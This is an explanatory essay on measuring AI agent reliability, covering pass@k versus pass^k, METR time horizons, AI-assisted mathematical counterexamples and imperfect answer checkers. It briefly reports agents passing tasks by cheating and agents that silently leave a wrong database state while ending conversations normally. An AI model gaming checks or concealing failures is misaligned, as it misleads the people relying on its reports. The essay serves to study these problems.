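Four of the other models didn't solve a single task on all 20 attempts, and one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, failed 504 tasks every time.

Which model is best depends on the measure. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, ranks first on pass@20 but sixth on the published pass^20, while Claude Opus 5 ranks first on pass^20 and ninth on pass@20. The average scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt for nearly twice as many tasks.

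GPT-6 Astra resembles the selective agent, and Kimi-K3 resembles the erratic one. Their averages differ by less than one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time or failed every time on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 of the 507. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were at tasks that it never solved, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3. A company that could recognise those tasks in advance and keep them away from the agent would avoid most of GPT-6 Astra's failures but few of Kimi-K3's. Recognising them may not be possible, however. The type of business is only a rough guide, as GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 47% for the car insurer to 72% for the shop.

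Although Kimi-K3 looks like the better choice for a company that can retry failed tasks, retrying is less simple in this kind of work than pass@20 suggests. Somebody first has to notice the failure. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% the agent had changed something in the database and then ended the conversation normally. Nothing in the agent's behaviour would have alerted a customer. Outside a benchmark, the next attempt also has to start with the database as the last one left it, instead of a fresh copy.

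The published pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates. With 20 attempts and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved 20 times out of 20. For Kimi-K3 that is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%, rather than the published 17.6%. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in version because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it can't be used to distinguish weak models on hard tasks. This isn't a very good reason, because the plug-in estimate for a task solved 10 times out of 20 is about one in a million, which is effectively zero. The difference between the two estimates comes almost entirely from tasks that a model nearly always solves, such as one solved 19 times out of 20, which the plug-in estimate counts as 36% of a success.

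The choice of estimator can change how the models rank. The count of tasks solved every time is two higher for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Kimi-K3, but Claude Opus 4.6 ranks lower on the published figures. Claude Opus 5's 47.5% matches 241 ÷ 507, so it is probably the unbiased estimate, while the other models' figures are plug-in estimates. The paper usefully includes counts in the last two columns, which avoid this problem.

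Comparing the two measures can also show how a model has improved. The same researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B further on separate tasks in the Thinkingbox environment, and its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20 between the model before and after training. Apparently, the model succeeded more often at tasks it could already solve occasionally, but did not become able to solve many new ones.

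### Computer use and multi-stage analysis

The gap between the two measures also appears outside customer service. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. On OSWorld, a standard set of such tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten.

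The researchers then tested whether the random drawing of tokens caused the inconsistency between runs. They removed it for three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using code that makes runs repeatable. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. For each model, this share was still lower than the share solved in an average run, so random drawing did not fully explain the inconsistency. Small changes on the screen also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs when nothing changed, and 55.7% when two of the runs had purely cosmetic differences.

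In other work, agents fail much more consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 industrial quality-control tasks, three times each. Every task is a chain of statistical analyses in which an early result may rule out a later step. For example, if a gauge is untrustworthy, its measurements aren't worth analysing. The models' pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and their pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

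Pass@3 is notably low here. Models failed most of the tasks they failed once on all three attempts, so retries would have gained little. They mostly failed by carrying on when they should have stopped or changed their approach. On 18 tasks, the correct response to a failed check was to switch to a different analysis. The best model solved two of these tasks on all three attempts, and 11 of the 13 models solved none that consistently. In 216 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks, the agent calculated how well a factory process met its specifications even though the earlier check had shown that the process was too unstable for the calculation to mean anything.

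### Harmless variation

One objection to pass^k is that it penalizes agents for harmless variation. A good accountant might prepare the same return in a different order each year without being unreliable. Sometimes variation is useful, as when people want ten different slogans and will use only the best. In that case, pass@k is the natural measure.

The pass^k metric counts only outcomes. In τ-bench and Thinkingbox, an agent may ask its questions in any order, look up records it doesn't need and recover from its own errors, as long as the database is right at the end. An agent that succeeds on all 20 attempts gets a perfect score even if it takes a different route each time.

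This reply depends on the quality of the grading. If several outcomes are acceptable and the grader recognises only one, an agent that alternates between them will seem unreliable. Thinkingbox avoids this problem by leaving out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, but that also removes a common kind of office work. OSWorld's instructions are sometimes vague, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote them to spell out what the grader would check. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, which matched its average single-attempt success rate with the original instructions. Some of its earlier failures were therefore reasonable readings of an unclear request. These were not the main problem, though, since many tasks still had mixed results under the clearer instructions, and another model, Kimi 2.5, gained only 2.5 percentage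 points.

The quality control tasks raise a similar doubt. The automatic grader counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Human experts reviewed 32 such errors and found that 17 of the reports relied on the invalid results. The other 15 left them out or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A client who read only the report would have had no complaint about those 15 on this point.

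### Which k, and what counts as a pass

The other common objection is that k is arbitrary. A large enough k can make any imperfect agent look hopeless. One that is right 99% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of 82% and a pass^1000 of practically zero. Readers also can't compare figures with different values of k. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in real software products, reports a pass^3 of 58.8% for Kimi-K3, while Kimi-K3's published pass^20 on Thinkingbox is 17.6%. The tasks also differ, so readers can't tell from these two numbers alone how much of the gap is due to k.

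But someone with a particular job in mind can choose k to fit it. Suppose the furniture maker has to file a sales tax return every month, and the work hardly changes from month to month. Then pass^12 is the chance of a year without a mistake. An agent that gets the return right 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of this, which the owner may find more informative than the 95%. No single k is right for a general benchmark, so the best solution is to publish the number of successes on every task. Readers can then calculate both measures for any k up to the number of attempts.

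The pass mark can be just as arbitrary when a grader gives scores from 0 to 1 instead of a pass or fail. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets the mark at 0.75 and checks how much the ranking of models by pass^3 depends on it, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80 gave rankings with a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original. At a pass mark of 0.90, the correlation fell to 0.74, so a user with very strict standards might prefer a different model.

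In one respect, pass^k is too lenient. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench repeats a task without deliberately changing the conditions or making a tool fail. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly treat consistency over repeated runs as only one part of reliability. The simulated customers also tend to be easy to deal with, and in Thinkingbox they always cooperate and never change their minds. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities, some confrontational or easily distracted. On the same task, a customer support agent passed every time with some personalities and half the time with others. They ran only 19 of these conversations, so the size of the difference means little, but a company whose customers are often angry would be unwise to rely on a pass^k measured with patient ones.

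## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

Suppose an accountant needs twenty minutes for the furniture maker's monthly sales tax return and two working days for its annual return. An AI agent that nearly always gets the monthly return right may still fail at the annual one most of the time. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to go wrong, and they also tend to be harder in other ways.

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, bases a widely quoted measure of AI progress on this pattern. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

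### From human times to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for attempts that passed by cheating.
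3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. It puts task length on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as the same distance.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Two numbers fix the shape of each agent's curve: h, the 50% horizon, and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a research note on its statistics, METR gives a formula from which anyone can calculate the horizon at any success rate p:

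success rate at length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an agent with h = 10 hours and β = 0.8. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^1.25 is about 0.177, so the 80% horizon is about 106 minutes. For 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so an agent with a "ten-hour horizon" would be 99% dependable only at tasks that take a person about 2 minutes or less.

A β of 0.8 is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that when GPT-5 came out, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of 0.81.

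### Mistakes that multiply

The simplest explanation for the fall is that mistakes accumulate. If a tax return takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the return, the chance of a correct return is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 69 steps it is 50%, and at 200 steps it is 13%. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps the agent can complete half the time, from 69 to 138.

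In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's results, using time instead of steps. In his constant-hazard model, every stretch of a task carries the same risk of failure, however much work the agent has already done. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks will complete a quarter of twenty-hour tasks and an eighth of thirty-hour tasks:

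success rate at length t = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

horizon at rate p = h × log₂(1/p)

With the same 50% horizon of ten hours, the two models make very different predictions about the other success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve (β = 0.8) | Horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57 hours | 23 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 106 minutes | 193 minutes |
| 90% | 38 minutes | 91 minutes |
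| 99% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

A constant hazard would have put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above METR's estimate of 25. But that gap isn't enough to reject the constant-hazard model, because METR's estimate depends on the curve it chose. METR tried several alternatives, including a Weibull curve, which generalises the constant-hazard model by letting the risk per hour rise or fall with length. The Weibull curve predicted held-back results about as well as the ordinary logistic did, and a logistic curve with the same β for every agent predicted them best. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

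A mixture of different kinds of task wouldn't have a constant hazard even if each kind did. Suppose half of a firm's tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on the easy ones and 2 hours on the hard ones. Its 50% horizon over the whole mixture is about 6.5 hours. A constant hazard with that half-life would give an 80% horizon of 125 minutes, but the actual figure is 82 minutes, because the hard tasks cause failures even when they are short. Any real collection of tasks is a mixture, which may be one reason METR's curves are so shallow.

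### When an agent can recover

Multiplying the success rates of each step assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it checks each step and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The per-step rates still multiply, but the overall success rate falls about ten times more slowly as steps are added.

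The number of steps matters much less if the agent can check the whole result and has enough time to keep working until it passes. An accountant whose balance sheet doesn't balance goes back to look for the error, several times if necessary. Success then depends more on whether the check can detect the mistake. Balancing the accounts will expose a mistyped figure, but it won't reveal that the accountant valued the timber by a method the tax authority doesn't accept. The accountant chooses the method once, whether the ledgers run to ten pages or a thousand, so the risk of this mistake doesn't grow much with length either.

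Long tasks in METR's sense leave a lot of room to recover from mistakes. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. But if the attempts at those problems are independent, the chance of solving all of them is exactly the product of the chances of solving each one.

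The arithmetic can also fail because mistakes cluster. Imagine an agent that misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and then gets 10% of its steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine runs. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes a 100-step return 90% of the time instead of 37%, without correcting any mistakes.

### A study of four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured the fall directly. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally among four lengths, judged by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. A plot of success against length is what they call a reliability decay curve. These are some of the single-attempt success rates in the simpler scaffold:

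| Time a person needs | Average of ten models | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-4.5 Air | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 81.8% | 78.8% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 34.3% |

GLM-4.5 Air was the best model at the shortest tasks but only the fourth best at the longest, so a ranking based on short tasks can mislead a buyer with long ones. The type of work mattered even more. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is evidently a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person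 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

They also conclude that success falls faster than multiplication predicts, but on the whole their data show it falling more slowly. They treat a task in the 30-minute to 2-hour group as four short ones and predict that Qwen3 30B should succeed 0.758^4, or 33%, of the time. It succeeded 22.2% of the time. But when the same calculation is done for all ten models, eight of them did better than predicted at that length. Mistral 24B succeeded on 62.6% of the tasks, when the prediction was 29.5%. Four is also a low multiple, since these tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and a higher multiple would have made the predictions lower still.

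Khanal and colleagues blame the rapid falls on agents that persist in an early mistake. They report that GLM-4.5 Air did not finish even the first part of the task in 1% of its attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of its attempts at the longest. This fits poorly with the constant-hazard model, in which the opening minutes of a long task are no riskier than those of a short one. The long tasks were probably harder from the start, though a longer first part could also explain the rise. The researchers' software also stopped any attempt that used more than 120,000 tokens of input, which may have cut off some long attempts that would have succeeded.

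Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models whose results vary more on long tasks than on short ones, since the four best models had this property. That advice is hard to accept because the ratio of the two variances adds almost nothing to what the success rates already show. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is small when p is near 100%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of attempts at the two shorter lengths and 83.2% at the two longer ones. Those rates alone imply that its variance would rise by a factor of 2.4, and the measured factor was 2.6.

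### What a 50% success rate is made of

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might succeed about half the time on each two-hour task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail the rest. According to METR, actual behavior is between these extremes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes, in the middle of that range.

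If the chance of success had been 50% on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. They had the same result on about two thirds, so GPT-5 was much closer to the selective agent than to the erratic one.

The same pattern appears across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been unanimous (all passes or all failures), but 83% were. Whether an agent can do a task therefore depends a lot on factors unrelated to the task's length.

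Length is an especially poor guide to difficulty for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for the models and found that difficulty hardly rose with length in that range, but rose fairly steadily outside it. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

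For the accounting firm, the length of a job gives only a first estimate of the agent's chance of success. If the agent's horizon is two days and the annual return takes two days, the firm shouldn't assume that every client has an even chance of a correct return, because the agent may get some clients' returns right every year and others wrong every year.

### How much to trust the numbers

METR originally gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR stresses that these error bars should be taken seriously and that the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. It sees little point in caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

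Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because that model had done so well on a handful of optimisation problems. The time people take to complete each task is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228-task collection in January 2026, includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people successfully on only five of them. It estimated the other lengths, and believes that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the truth.

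METR doesn't fit the 80% horizons independently, so they need extra care. It fits one curve with two parameters to all the results, so results on short tasks affect the predictions for long ones, and vice versa. METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the whole curve too shallow.

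People have publicly disputed how far off the 80% figures are. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes between a task of average difficulty for its length and a random task of that length. The success rate on a random task is what matters to a user, and a few very hard tasks pull it down. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for the average task but 48 seconds for the random one. By its estimate, METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

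Commenters who work with METR replied that its curve is fitted to all the tasks, including hard ones, so it already comes close to describing a random task. The post's author conceded having misdescribed METR's method, but still doubted that it measured a random task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician thought the disagreement might come from tasks whose human times were estimated. Those estimates add noise, which only one of the two analyses counted as variation in difficulty. It seems safest to treat an 80% horizon as a rough estimate.

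METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken graders made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. The 2 minutes and 9 minutes calculated earlier are therefore extrapolations from a curve, and no benchmark has tested them.

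### The latest horizons

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

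The first four rows are METR's estimates from January 2026, when the larger set of tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the estimates for some recent models, so the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is probably a little high. The last interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the leading models had by then solved nearly all the tasks in the set.

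By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update's time horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra is about a working week of human work, and it is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's task collection now includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any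 of the designs useful, as *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports. The working-week figure therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer.

Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a different index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a large gap is plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR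 found that agents do worse on messier ones.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

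### People fail at long tasks too

METR calculates a task's length only from the people who finished it, and many didn't. A logistic curve fitted to the human attempts gives a success rate of 50% on tasks of about 98 minutes and about 22% on tasks of 16 hours. By METR's standard, its human testers had a shorter time horizon than GPT-5, whose original figure was 137 minutes.

Some critics conclude that agents shouldn't be judged by a fixed success rate. If skilled people complete only a fifth of 16-hour tasks, it is odd to say that an agent can't handle such tasks until it completes half of them. They propose instead measuring the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than people. For GPT-5 this was about four and a half hours, where both the model and the human testers succeeded roughly 35% of the time. On longer tasks the people did better because their success rate fell more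 slowly.

This measure becomes extremely sensitive to the data when the two curves have nearly the same slope. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was almost parallel to the human one, and the crossing point came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people had completed half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point would have been 36 minutes.

The human success rate could easily have been different. METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so it ignores failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. Counting them would have made the tasks longer and, by ErnestScribbler's estimate, raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The testers also started each task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster and probably fail less often.

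The critics are right that nobody should expect an agent to meet a standard that competent people can't. But whatever success rate the job requires, the accounting firm still needs a fixed rate to work out how many wrong returns to expect. To decide whether the agent is better than its staff, the firm would also have to count the returns that accountants who know the furniture maker's books get wrong.

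## Cases in which one success is enough

The accounting firm has to count failures because it will use the agent for one client after another, and every wrong return harms someone. Mathematicians who want an agent to settle an open question need only one correct proof. They can throw away every failed attempt, and once they have the proof, they don't need the agent to answer the question again.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

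In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the help of Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map never sends two very close points to the same place. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends any two points to the same place, and another polynomial map reverses it.

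Alpöge's map turns three numbers, x, y and z, into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, at the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first formula then gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra.

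In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample an "extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could have had more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day as Alpöge's announcement, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

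Mathematicians could accept Alpöge's map as a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture without knowing how many attempts had failed. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, apart from the use of AI. He accepted it anyway, and worked out how somebody could have found such a map with elementary mathematics. Gao has since constructed further examples in every dimension above two in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026). Alpöge's success does not settle the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

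### A disproof that needed experts

Some results are harder to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a carefully scaled square grid, the number of such pairs is n raised to a power slightly above 1, which approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

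The model treated the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi and replaced them with numbers from more complicated systems. Checking this takes a specialist, and OpenAI asked Daniel Litt because he knew some of the number theory involved. He and eight other mathematicians published a shorter, human-verified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

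OpenAI had been running the model on a collection of Erdős problems. It verified the proof for this one before measuring how often its models could solve the problem. The conjecture would still be false even if that rate had been one in ten thousand.

### The next problem

The success rate still matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will solve next. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Litt called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself and not as a leading indicator. A result can have great value in itself and still be a poor basis for a forecast.

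In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says he first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He doesn't say that the model did get lucky.

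Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible sets. For the unit-distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use a sequence of ever larger number systems. This list is short, though the first hint helps more than its length suggests because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the human proof of a closely related conjecture, about how many different distances n points must have, would need a much longer list.

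If Gowers is right, the disproof is evidence that AI will solve other problems with short hints, and weaker evidence about problems that need several surprising ideas. This fits Thomas Bloom's view that people missed the construction because finding it required a mathematician to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right theory. Gowers still bet that progress would not stall soon, and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October suggest he was right.

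Later successes on similar problems are better evidence about the next problem, but they aren't independent of the first success. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that found the central idea of the unit-distance disproof in 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. This makes it less likely that the idea was one model's fluke. However, the researchers picked the problem after OpenAI's success, so they knew it was within reach. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro refuted a conjecture related to the Jacobian one from a single prompt. But the prompt included what was, in Gowers's terms, a valuable hint, since it stated that the Jacobian conjecture was false and raised the question of whether a small counterexample to the other one might exist.

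### Trying again with a checker

Failed attempts at a proof do no harm because someone can check each proof and reject the wrong ones. The same is true of any work with a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance of having a right answer after k independent attempts is then pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. An agent that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing a right answer within 100 attempts, and it needs 100 attempts on average (1 ÷ p). If each attempt costs $5, a right answer costs about $500, which is cheap for only some problems.

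Now suppose that the checker also passes 5% of wrong answers. In 10,000 attempts, the agent produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts all of the right answers and 495 of the wrong ones, so only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right. In general, if the checker passes a share a of wrong answers,

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)a)

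The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. They only make it more likely that the checker will accept something. This agent gets its first accepted answer after about 17 attempts on average, and that answer is wrong five times out of six.

The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right for agents and checkers of different quality.

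| Agent's success rate per attempt | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Checker passes 1% | Checker passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |

A checker that is good enough for a strong agent may therefore be useless for a weak one. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the checker can pass only about one wrong answer in 1,900 for 95% of accepted answers to be right. Two checkers that each pass 5% of wrong answers would together pass 0.25% if their mistakes were unrelated, which would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. But two copies of one model reading the same proof will probably miss the same errors.

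Even a poor checker saves work if experts review the answers it accepts, since they have to read 595 answers instead of 10,000. Aletheia's check of its own answers to the Erdős problems saved work in this way, although fewer than a third of the answers it passed on were technically correct.

### Where checks are cheap and sound

Explicit counterexamples like Alpöge's have the best checks, because arithmetic alone can verify them. For longer arguments, Isabelle and similar programs can confirm every step, but they confirm only the statement somebody typed in, so a person still has to check that it is the intended one. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also points to optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster. A computer can measure how good a solution is even when nobody knows the best possible one.

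Tests of ordinary software are just as easy to run, but passing them is weaker evidence of success. Kapoor and colleagues note that the people who maintain the programs would reject many of the AI-written repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a standard software benchmark. The tests check whether the program behaves correctly in certain cases, while the maintainers also care about whether they will be able to understand the code later.

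Office work is often harder to check than it looks. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes the database check in the Thinkingbox benchmark. The check works because the benchmark's makers already know what the records should contain. A company handling a new customer request usually has no such answer key. The accounting firm didn't have one either, so two accountants had to go through the furniture maker's return line by line.

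Peer review of scientific papers is among the least dependable checks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. That result is much weaker evidence of good research than a verified proof is of good mathematics.

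### When once is too often

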